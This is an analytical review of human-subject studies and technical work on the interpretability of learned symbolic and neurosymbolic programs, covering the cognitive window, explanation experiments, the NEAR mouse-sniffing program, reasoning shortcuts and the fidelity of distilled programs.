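This means that p holds between X and Y if there is some Z such that q1 holds between X and Z, and q2 holds between Z and Y. If q1 stands for "father of" and q2 for "mother of", then X is Y's maternal grandfather. Four rules of this form, one for each way of assigning "father of" or "mother of" to q1 and q2, define "grandparent".

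The researchers disguised a family tree as invented chemistry so that the students wouldn't recognise it. They replaced the people with two-letter codes, and the students had to work out when a reaction was "exothermic", which was the grandparent relation renamed. A learning system called Metagol found the four rules from a few test results.

The 43 participants were cognitive science students who knew Prolog and logic well. At first, 22 of them saw only the observations and the test results. Thirteen of these tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. All 22 then answered seven questions about new cases, read Metagol's rules, and answered seven more. The other 21 did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules. The mean scores out of seven, excluding the student who found the rule, were as follows.

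| Group | After examples alone | After reading the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Rules at once | not tested | 4.33 |

The paper's main result is the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, but those students had already practised on one set of questions, so comparing the two groups gives a fairer estimate of how much the explanation helped. The difference between 4.33 and 1.76 is a large effect of 37 percentage points, or about 33 if we include the excluded student, who had full marks.

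The task left plenty of room for a program to help. Five of the seven questions were about whether a relation held between two given objects, so random guessing would have earned 2.5 points on those, on average. The students who had only the examples scored less than that, probably because many of them gave up or applied a wrong rule. Muggleton and colleagues wanted a concept that people could not work out on their own, and the experiment shows that such concepts exist and that trained readers can apply a written rule for them. It does not show how much a program helps when people can already learn something from the data, or when they do not know Prolog.

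In another experiment, 78 students read programs for four family relations. Some saw familiar names such as "father", and others saw only codes. The familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Students who could say which relation a program defined also answered more questions correctly. For "grandparent", they averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for students who could not name the relation. The researchers note that identifying the relation may have helped students answer the questions, or answering the questions may have helped them identify the relation.

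The hardest of the four was "ancestor", which has a recursive definition. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of an ancestor of Y. Written with "father" and "mother", this takes four short rules, while "great-grandparent" takes eight. Yet only 32 students named "ancestor" correctly, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". The eight rules for "great-grandparent" repeat one simple pattern, but to follow "ancestor" the reader has to use the definition again while working through it.

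### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues then asked when a learned program would help its readers and when it would harm them. They proposed a "cognitive window", a range of program complexity within which reading can be useful. Michie (1982) discussed a forerunner of this idea, the "human window", in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*. The cognitive window has two limits, one on the size of the program and one on the effort of running it in one's head.

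The size limit treats a person who learns a rule as a kind of search program, which looks through possible rules and can handle only so many. To count the possibilities, the researchers borrow a result about their own learning systems. These systems build each clause, or single rule, from a template such as

P(A, B) ← Q(A, B), R(B).

The system replaces the letters P, Q and R with predicates from its language. Suppose there are m templates, each with a head (the part before the arrow) and at most j conditions (the parts after it), and p predicates to put in these places. There are m ways to choose the template and at most p^(1+j) ways to fill it, so there are at most m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. A program of n clauses makes this choice n times, which gives

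B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

In the game that Ai and colleagues used, there were four templates with at most two conditions each, and two predicates, one for making a move and one for counting a certain pattern on the board. That allows 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. For a program of four clauses,

B = 4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576.

The figure is 1,024 for two clauses and about 34 billion for seven. The count is rough because it leaves out the new names that learned programs also contain, such as "won in two moves".

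Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation does harm if its program comes from a larger space than its readers can search. Their limit on that space, B, depends on the language and on only one measure of the readers, n, which is the greatest number of clauses that everyone in the group can take in. If the program and the limit refer to the same language, the program exceeds the limit when it has more than n clauses. Researchers have to measure n.

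The other limit concerns the mental work of applying the program. Ai and colleagues measure this work by listing everything a person would have to hold in mind while running the program and counting the symbols. A board with nine squares counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board. The request "find a move from this board" counts as 12, because it contains the name of the operation, the board and an unknown result. Once the person has found a move, the statement contains two boards and counts as 21. Recording that the step succeeded adds 1, so the total for the step is 34.

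The researchers compare this total with the work needed to run a reference solution, a program that solves the task with as few primitives as possible. If the learned program takes at least as much work to run, they predict that reading it won't help.

Their test case was noughts and crosses. The reference solution knows only how to make a move and how to recognise a win, so to plan two moves ahead it has to consider the opponent's replies. The learned program can also count pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its three rules are, in ordinary words:

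- To win in one move, make a move that wins.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two moves.

| Rule | Clauses | Cheaper to run than the reference solution? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No, the same | No benefit |
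| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Inside the window |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Harm, if readers can manage fewer than seven clauses |

The three-move rule needs seven clauses because it includes the two-move rule. Being inside the window does not guarantee a benefit, because the conjecture only covers when to expect no benefit.

### The Island Game

Most adults already play noughts and crosses well, so Ai and colleagues disguised it as the Island Game. Two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories that share a resource. These winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly, but players can no longer see them as lines.

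Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each rule. They then trained on nine positions, picking one of two moves and learning which was right. Some also saw text and pictures, based on the learned rules, explaining why the right move worked and the wrong one failed. Finally, everyone chose moves in 15 rotated or mirrored versions of the original positions.

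Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 of 90 participants who had middling scores at the start, of whom 29 received explanations and 29 did not. The group with explanations did better afterwards on two-move positions (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Its performance fell on three-move positions (p = 0.005). The explanations made no clear difference on one-move positions.

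The window predicts this pattern, but there are several reasons for caution. Ai and colleagues excluded about a third of the participants because they already played well or struggled with the interface. They also tested three rules, each at a 5% significance threshold. With the common correction of dividing that threshold by three, the harm remains significant but the benefit does not. Three-move positions are also harder to play, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the rule's length from that of the position's difficulty.

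The limits on the number of clauses came from the same experiment. After the test, some participants described their strategies in writing, and the researchers counted how many of the program's primitives each answer mentioned. From these counts, they concluded the Mechanical Turk group could manage two clauses and a group of students could manage four. They used these limits to explain why the seven-clause rule did harm. Any limit from two to six would have explained the results equally well, so the experiment offers little support for any particular number.

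Thirteen students took part. After some dropped out and the researchers selected those with middling scores, only two who had studied alone remained to compare with seven who had seen explanations, and the comparison showed no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, involving undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and Mechanical Turk workers, had not shown consistent effects either. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results.

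Participants in the two groups also gave 86 written answers about three-move positions. None clearly explained the strategy, although many of those participants had chosen the right move, so playing well does not prove that someone has understood the rule as a rule. Overall, the trial is fair evidence that a correct symbolic explanation can leave people worse off, but much weaker evidence about where the window lies.

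### Teaching the parts first

If readers can take in only a few clauses at once, a teacher might present a long program in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list. Merging combines two ordered lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. Merge sort merges single items into ordered pairs, then pairs into fours, and continues until one list remains. Once a learning system has a definition of merging, its sorting program needs three rules instead of five.

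Participants arranged fruit by weight without seeing the weights, comparing two pieces at a time on a balance. Half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on the learned rules, while others only found out whether their answers were right. The researchers recruited 124 people, analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average, and measured how closely each final order matched the correct one.

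People who had learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task. Ai and colleagues had expected no effect on merging, because the learned program was already the reference solution and so could not save any effort, but they had expected sorting scores to improve. With about 20 people in each of the four groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers did conclude, from the comparisons people made on the balance, that explanations helped some of them adopt better sorting strategies.

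Forgetting could also explain the benefit of the order. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned sorting first worked through the merging material between their sorting lessons and the test, and may have forgotten more about sorting.

### Explanations written by language models

The game and sorting trials used templates written by hand to turn rules into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. A logic-learning system produced Prolog programs, two models trained on code described what the programs did, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models acting as judges scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The researchers checked the best-scoring explanations for mistakes before using them, and found a critical error in some high-scoring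 explanations for one task.

The explanations were meant to teach people how to find a fault quickly. In an electrical circuit with one broken part, the best first test splits the suspects as evenly as possible. The value of a test is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q),

where q is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four is worth 1 bit of information, a split of two and six is worth 0.81, and a split of one and seven 0.54. After three lessons on circuits, participants chose the first test in 15 problems. Five concerned circuits, five concerned blocked water pipes, and five asked them to find a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three.

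The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned by practice alone, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). By a common measure of effect size (the test statistic divided by the number of people minus one), people's group accounted for at most 1.6% of the variation in their ranked scores.

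The judges had nevertheless rated these explanations above those written by a single model without the code models' help. On the game and sorting tasks, they had also preferred the new method's explanations to the hand-written templates from the earlier trials. The judges used the expert's texts as reference answers, so their ratings do not directly compare the two kinds of explanation that people read. Still, people did not necessarily learn from explanations that a model rated highly. Any method that uses a language model in place of a human reader, including the reconstruction test of Bashir and colleagues, could have the same problem.

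In an exploratory analysis, Ai and colleagues looked at the 56 people who had done well at the start. Compared with those who only practised, people who read the expert's explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits, and people who read the model-written explanations scored 0.97 higher. On lists, the advantages were 1.35 and 1.31, but only among people who spent longer reading. On pipes, they were 1.26 and 0.93, among people who read quickly and only on the harder problems.

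These effects are very large, but the subgroups are small and differ from one task to the next. If researchers divide their data in enough ways, some differences of this size will appear by chance. The circuit result is worth testing again. The expert's texts were short and focused on the decision rule, while the models' were longer and more elaborate, so the wording of an explanation may matter as much as the program behind it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write better explanations.

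### Predicting the output of a rule set

In most studies, readers predict a program's output while looking at the program, which is a simpler task than learning. Readers who succeed show that they can carry out the program's steps, but they may not remember any of it afterwards or know what it is for.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which features of a program slow this work down. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, given facts such as the weather or the alien's mood. They invented this content so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to choose a suitable item, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

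Lage and colleagues wrote the rule sets by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time. Some rule sets had more lines or longer lines, some repeated the same condition more often, and some introduced new concepts. For example, a rule set might define "restless" as "pacing or humming" and then use "restless" in later rules.

New concepts slowed people down most, adding about 6 seconds each. Each extra line added only about 1 second, and repeating a condition had no significant effect. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rule set named and defined a concept than when it wrote out the same condition wherever it was needed. The researchers had expected the opposite. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, a 2018 forerunner of the study, had found the same pattern, with a difference of 12 to 15 seconds.

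This matters for systems that shorten programs by adding functions to a library. A reader who does not know a new function has to find its definition, understand it and remember it. Muggleton and colleagues found only limited evidence that such definitions help. A helper predicate for "parent" shortened the program for "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. When the program used codes as names and students had not been asked to think about its meaning first, they scored about 1.6 points out of seven higher with the helper, but even this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). In the alien experiments, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so people had little chance to benefit from learning it. A definition that the reader already knows should take much less effort to follow.

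None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so that harder rule sets took longer instead of causing more mistakes. Their selection of participants probably contributed too. They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those probably rushed through for the payment, but some may have been unable to follow the rules. The type of question did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes when they had to say what would happen if a fact changed than when they had to choose an item themselves.

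### Noticing that a model is wrong

To notice that a program has made a mistake, people need to know something that the program leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this together with prediction in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear formula. The simplest version was

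price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant.

Another version used eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula with its numbers, while others saw only its inputs and answer. Everyone saw the same flats, and the two versions gave almost identical prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

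In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As one would expect, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, below even those who saw no formula, although a linear formula with eight inputs is short by the standards of learned programs.

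Being able to predict the model's price estimates did not lead people to make better use of them. For ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature formula followed its estimates no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have made smaller errors by accepting their model's estimates.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a home with one bedroom. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct this mistake than people who could not, and their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

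In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had earlier distracted people from the flat itself. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed half of them a notice that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse without the notice, but the difference disappeared when the notice was shown, which suggests that the formula had distracted them.

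The same short formula made people better at predicting the model and worse at catching its errors, so the tests measure different abilities. A score based on how well readers calculate with a formula, like the one fitted to the survey of 334 people, doesn't measure whether those readers would notice when the formula is wrong. These results come from members of the public, one kind of model and a few unusual flats, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately.

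A readable formula can still help someone who is looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed to find flats that the model would misprice, and they found them by reading its coefficients. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, they could see that it would give a small flat with several bathrooms an absurd price. They point out that finding such a case would have been much harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, who were estimating prices and had no reason to suspect a fault, they were looking for one and had time to study the formula.

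## What the symbols stand for

People who read the formula for New York flats knew what a bathroom was, so they could at least have noticed that $350,000 was too much for one. The symbols in many learned programs are less familiar, so a reader may follow every step and still not know what the result means.

### Reading the program for "sniff"

Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate interpretability with the program that labels moments in recordings of two mice as "sniffing". In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) found this program with NEAR, a search method that builds programs from the top down. NEAR fills each missing part of a program with a small neural network, trains the network, and uses the resulting error to estimate how good the finished program could be.

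The recordings show a resident mouse and an intruder placed in its cage. For each video frame, the program receives 19 numbers, including the positions of the mice, their accelerations and the distance between them. Without its numbers, the learned program reads

map(if DistAffine(x) then AccAffine(x) else DistAffine(x)).

The operation "map" applies the rest of the program to every frame. DistAffine selects the distance, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. AccAffine does the same with four accelerations, each with its own weight. Writing d for the distance and a₁ to a₄ for the accelerations, the program computes a score:

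if 0.0217d − 0.2785 > 0

then 3.7426 − 0.0007a₁ + 0.0055a₂ + 0.0051a₃ − 0.0025a₄

else 1.822 − 0.2143d.

Shah and colleagues base their reading, "close together, or else similar accelerations", partly on the large constant in the last line.

The condition switches at d = 0.2785/0.0217, or about 12.8. The score for nearby mice changes sign at d = 1.822/0.2143, or about 8.5. The paper gives no units for these distances and doesn't state whether a positive or a negative score means "sniff". The two readings give opposite labels for two mice that are hardly accelerating.

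| Distance | Score | Label if positive means "sniff" | Label if negative means "sniff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.5 | 0 to 1.82 | sniff | no sniff |
| 8.5 to 12.8 | −0.93 to 0 | no sniff | sniff |
| Above 12.8 | about 3.74 | sniff | no sniff |

The researchers' reading makes sense only if positive means "sniff". Even then, it leaves out the band between 8.5 and 12.8. It also implies that two mice sitting still at opposite ends of the cage get a higher score than any two mice that are close together.

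Whether the accelerations matter depends on their range, which the paper doesn't give. To change the label of distant mice, the four acceleration terms must add up to less than −3.74. If the inputs had been rescaled to lie between −3 and 3, as is common in machine learning, the sum would stay within about ±0.04, and every pair of distant mice would be labeled "sniffing". If accelerations run into the hundreds, they can easily change the label. For example, a₂ = −700 is enough on its own.

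The constants rule out the reading that the score depends only on the difference between the two mice's accelerations. Such a score would stay the same when both accelerations changed by the same amount, so the weights would have to sum to zero. They sum to 0.0074, whatever order the inputs are in. A weighted sum also cannot test whether a difference is small, because a large difference raises the score in one direction and lowers it in the other.

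There is a further complication in the word "if". Training by gradual adjustment works badly with sudden jumps, so the language replaces the condition with a blend of both branches:

score = w × (then branch) + (1 − w) × (else branch),

where w = 1/(1 + exp(−β(0.0217d − 0.2785))).

A large β would make this behave like an ordinary condition, but the experiments set β to 1. The acceleration branch therefore has 43% of the weight even at distance zero, and 87% at a distance of 100. When all accelerations are zero, the blended score is positive up to a distance of about 40, slightly negative from there to about 73, and positive again beyond that. The label no longer changes at 8.5 or 12.8, so a reader who gives "if" its usual programming meaning would misread the program.

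A list of the inputs, with their order, units and ranges, and a note on the sign of the score would easily settle most of these questions. Anyone with the data and the code could presumably write both. Without them, the printed program is not enough to support the interpretation beneath it, although it looks complete.

The tracking data reduce each mouse to a single point on its body, and the "distance" d is the distance between those two points. It doesn't measure how far the resident's nose is from the intruder, although experts labelled a frame "sniff" if the resident was sniffing any part of the intruder.

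Shah and colleagues also give two other programs for the same label. The shorter one uses position, and they interpret it as predicting a sniff when the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. Its F1 score is 0.22, compared with 0.48 for a neural network (F1 combines missed sniffs and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). The position rule is easy to understand, but it describes where mice sniffed in these videos and would probably fail if someone turned the camera around. The longer program combines position, velocity and distance and scores 0.46, but the researchers found it harder to interpret.

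One program predicts which basketball player has the ball. Its learned structure adds a function of the players' positions to a function of the ball's position, then multiplies this sum by a second sum of the same form. Shah and colleagues interpret the product as a distance between the players and the ball. That interpretation is correct only if the learned weights make the sums subtract one position from the other, which the structure allows but does not require.

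The reviewers of *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (NeurIPS 2020) recommended evaluating interpretability. In their published summary, they point out that a model is not interpretable just because it isn't a neural network.

### Names and invented predicates

Only the names DistAffine and AccAffine suggest that the sniff program is about distance and acceleration. Good names help people read programs. In experiments by Muggleton and colleagues, students understood rules about families better with familiar names than with codes. Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 professional programmers found faults in code about 19% faster when its names were whole words instead of letters or abbreviations.

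Names can also mislead. In another experiment from 2017, Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson asked nine developers to work out what six pieces of production code did, with either the original variable names or single letters in their place. For three of the six, the original names gave no significant advantage. The researchers attributed this to poor and even misleading names.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that many of the unnamed functions that library learning produces are familiar. Some match Boolean operations such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A library learned from physics equations contained basic vector algebra. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had explored whether human programmers could reuse such functions. People reading the alien rules took longer when they had to look up a new concept.

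An invented symbolic function at least has a definition, so a person who names it "XOR" can check all four combinations of inputs and be certain the name is right. If the function is a neural network, people can only test it on examples.

### When a neural network supplies the symbols

Many neurosymbolic programs get their symbols from a network that looks at an image. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a simplified driving system of this kind. A network estimates how likely it is that a dashcam image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and a rule tells the car to stop if it contains either. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. If the two are treated as independent, the probability of "stop" is

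1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

A person can check this calculation and see that the red light contributed most. But, as with the cat on the table, the rule does not show what in the image led the network to output 0.9.

Developers usually train such systems only on the final answer, here "stop" or "go", because labelling every red light and pedestrian is expensive. The network can then learn any meanings for its symbols that produce the right answers. Marconato and colleagues say a reasoning shortcut occurs when a system predicts accurately and follows its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols.

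The driving system's rule tells the car to stop for either a red light or a pedestrian. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so more data of the same kind cannot expose the mistake. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that such a model can perfectly classify even an exhaustive training set.

But the explanation is false. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system's explanation would be that the light was red. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when people are in the road. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not protect them either, because it would apply only to the symbol named "pedestrian".

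Marra and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network reads three images of handwritten digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Giving the network the actual sums helps, but may not be enough. Suppose the training data consist of two pairs of images: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The network reads each image separately and assigns it a number from 0 to 9. There are ten ways to assign numbers that add up to 9 and six ways to assign numbers that add up to 5, so 60 combinations fit the data. One is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts. A third example, 5 + 5 = 10, fixes the meaning of the 5 and therefore of the 4, and leaves five shortcuts. A fourth, 5 + 3 = 8, removes the remaining five.

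For some rules, no set of examples is enough to determine what the symbols stand for. If the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere changes none of the answers. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules.

### How common shortcuts are

Nobody has a good estimate of how often shortcuts occur in systems in real use. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases in which standard training produced shortcuts on research benchmarks, but they think it is hard to tell how often this happens in practice.

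In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) measured how often correct answers came from correct symbols. They compared systems whose networks had learned through a symbolic program with systems that prompted a general-purpose model for the symbols. Among questions that only the trained system answered correctly, it had used the true symbols for 0% on a test of family relationships, 14% on a test of object arrangements, and 16% on a test of identifying plants from their leaves.

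The researchers chose the cases where the two systems disagreed, and shortcuts are likely to be more common there, so the figures of 84% or more can't be applied to all correct answers. They also counted cases where the program itself was imperfect, so only a wrong symbol could lead to the right answer. In one of the family stories, the trained network output a made-up fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then reached the correct conclusion.

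The plant program is a decision tree from a forestry database, with questions about a leaf's edge, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues asked people to judge the trained network's symbols against the photographs. People rejected 59% of its descriptions of edges, 60% of its descriptions of shapes and 47% of its descriptions of textures. But their agreement with one another was modest for edges and shapes (0.32 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and barely better than chance for textures (0.05). A question such as "is the leaf smooth or glossy?" is easy to understand, but a photograph may not show the answer.

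### What reduces them

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the final answers. If people mark the pedestrians in the training images, training penalises a network that reports them as red lights. In the worst case, though, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and twenty yes-or-no concepts can combine in more than a million ways. Using a language or vision model to produce the labels takes less human work but introduces the model's own mistakes. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels prevented all shortcuts on tests with digits and simple shapes, but not on real driving images.

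A variant that needs fewer labels uses only a few labelled, typical examples of each concept, called prototypes, and has the network classify new images by their similarity to these. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that prototypes significantly improved the learned concepts, including on driving images, although Marconato and colleagues note that prototypes did not remove every shortcut on those images either. The method assumes that examples of the same concept form a recognisable cluster. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that earlier versions need a training objective designed by hand for each task.

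Extra rules can also help. A red and a green light should not be on together, so a network that reports pedestrians as red lights will break this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. The rule helps only if someone thinks of it and the training images include such moments. For adding digits, there is no sensible rule to add, because the rules of arithmetic are already complete.

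Developers can instead train the same network on a second task. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product of two digits as well as the sum. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, this removes all but three of the 59 shortcuts. Those three swap the 4 and the 5, the 3 and the 2, or both, which changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues overlook them when they state that only the correct meanings remain. An additional example such as 5 + 5 = 10 would still be needed to tell the 4 from the 5.

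A system's design also affects whether it learns shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that tying each network output to exactly one logical symbol greatly reduced shortcuts on digit tasks, compared with methods that pass on a spread of probabilities.

People can also correct wrong symbols while the system is running, for example when they see "red light" next to a picture of a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues list this as a promising approach but report no measurements of how well it works. The approach depends on people understanding the concepts, which is doubtful for a concept like the texture of a leaf. People also need a reason to check the symbols, and they may not have one when a shortcut produces the right answers. Marconato and colleagues expect users and even researchers to assume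 that a symbol means what its name suggests.

One way to find shortcuts without labelling concepts is to train several networks on the same task and compare their symbols. If all of them give correct answers but differ on which images contain red lights, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching symbols are weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides a standard set of tests for this research and describes shortcuts as an open problem. In the August 2026 revision of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding a remedy that doesn't require expensive labelling as an open problem.

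### Prompts as primitives

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, replace specially trained networks with written instructions to a language model. Their LLM-Symbolic Programs use a language with only three forms of expression:

α ::= x | switch({α = yᵢ : αᵢ}) | LLM(x, s)

The input, such as a picture, is x. LLM(x, s) prompts the language model to judge x according to an instruction s, and "switch" selects the next step based on the answer. The result is a decision tree with questions in ordinary English. A program for identifying creatures in a video game might first check whether the creature has wings and, if it does, then check their colour.

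The language model also writes the instructions. It receives labelled examples and summarises the rule that seems to separate them. The method then extends the tree at the leaf with the most errors, using only the examples that reach that leaf, and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues call such programs inherently interpretable because the instructions are in natural language. They acknowledge that the language model does the "non-interpretable processing of raw signals" into concepts, and compare this to human perception, which nobody fully understands either. This defence is reasonable, because a birdwatcher can use a field guide without knowing how her brain recognises a hooked beak.

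But the field guide works because birdwatchers mostly agree on which beaks are hooked. An instruction in a program explains the model's decisions only if the model applies it roughly as a human reader would, and the text alone cannot guarantee this. The learning method keeps instructions that lead to accurate predictions, which they might do for reasons that have little to do with their wording. The same program may also behave differently if the provider replaces the language model with a new version. Researchers can test for these problems by having people follow the instructions on the same pictures and comparing their answers with the model's at each step.

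In a related approach by Stein and colleagues, the language model only extracts the symbols, and an ordinary program, for example in Python, does the reasoning. Because the model isn't trained on the program's answers, it is never rewarded for a wrong symbol that happens to give the right result. This removes one cause of shortcuts, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes. The best trained systems were more accurate than the best prompted ones by 11 percentage points on sums of handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves. The best prompted systems led by 39 points on family relationships and 15 on arrangements of objects. The prompted models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and larger models generally did better in these tests, so current ones would probably narrow the gaps on the first three tasks.

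### Symbols as checkpoints

Yang accepts that most of a large model will remain opaque and proposes to make it readable only at certain points. Each of these checkpoints would be a symbol that meets Yang's two requirements: people understand it, and the rest of the computation depends on it. A person or another program could then inspect and change the symbol before the model acts.

Yang's example is a customer-service system that handles refund requests. Neural networks interpret the request, but the refund amount appears as an explicit value, which the company can check and correct before paying. Yang argues that a large model needs several checkpoints, because a single one cannot show which step caused a bad result. But making every part readable would remove most of a network's capacity to store concepts, since networks store many more concepts than they have dimensions.

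The proposal includes no experiments, and Yang lists serious obstacles. Nobody has built a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. The Cyc project, which began writing down common-sense knowledge in the 1980s, shows how difficult it is to build one by hand. Existing systems of this type mostly follow a fixed sequence of steps for a single task.

Checkpoints are also vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts. In the driving system that reports pedestrians as red lights, "red light" is a readable symbol and the decision depends on it, so changing it from "yes" to "no" makes the car drive on. The system therefore appears to meet both of Yang's requirements. A refund amount is easier to trust because it is the sum that the company will pay. If another checkpoint reads "the parcel arrived damaged", an auditor has to check the customer's photographs to see whether it did.

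## Programs drawn from a trained network: what do they explain?

Even if every symbol in a program has a clear meaning, it may be unclear what the program as a whole describes. This often happens with distilled programs, which imitate a trained neural network. Such a program could describe the data, the network's outputs, or the computation inside the network.

Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans and distils it into the rule "approve if monthly income is more than three times the repayment". The rule may describe which borrowers repaid their loans. It may also describe which applicants the network approves, including those it approves by mistake. But the network could reach the same decisions from postcodes and job titles, without comparing income with repayments. Evidence that the rule fits the borrowers, the network's decisions or the way it reaches them is not automatically evidence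 that the rule fits the other two.

### Agreement on outputs

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the program e and the network f give the same output:

F = (1/n) × Σ 1[e(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)].

The sum runs over n test inputs, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the outputs are numbers, researchers can instead use the average absolute difference between e(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ).

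Fidelity measures how often a program agrees with the network it was drawn from, whereas accuracy compares a model with the data. A program and a network that are each right 95% of the time may agree on every case, or on only 90% of cases if they never make a mistake on the same one.

High fidelity on a test set supports conclusions only about inputs from the same source as the test set. For example, if a program and a network agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of cases from that source.

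Wetzel built an example in which each data point has four inputs. In one class the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are both greater than 1, and in the other both are less than 1. A symbolic search on the labels produced a formula based on x₁x₂. A neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about a million weights, used the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ instead. Either quantity separates the classes, so a test on this data would show the formula matching the network almost perfectly. But they can disagree when one product is greater than 1 and the other is less than 1, a case the data set doesn't contain. If the products are 1.5 and 0.2, the formula puts the point in the first class, while a network that compares the sum with 2 puts it in the second.

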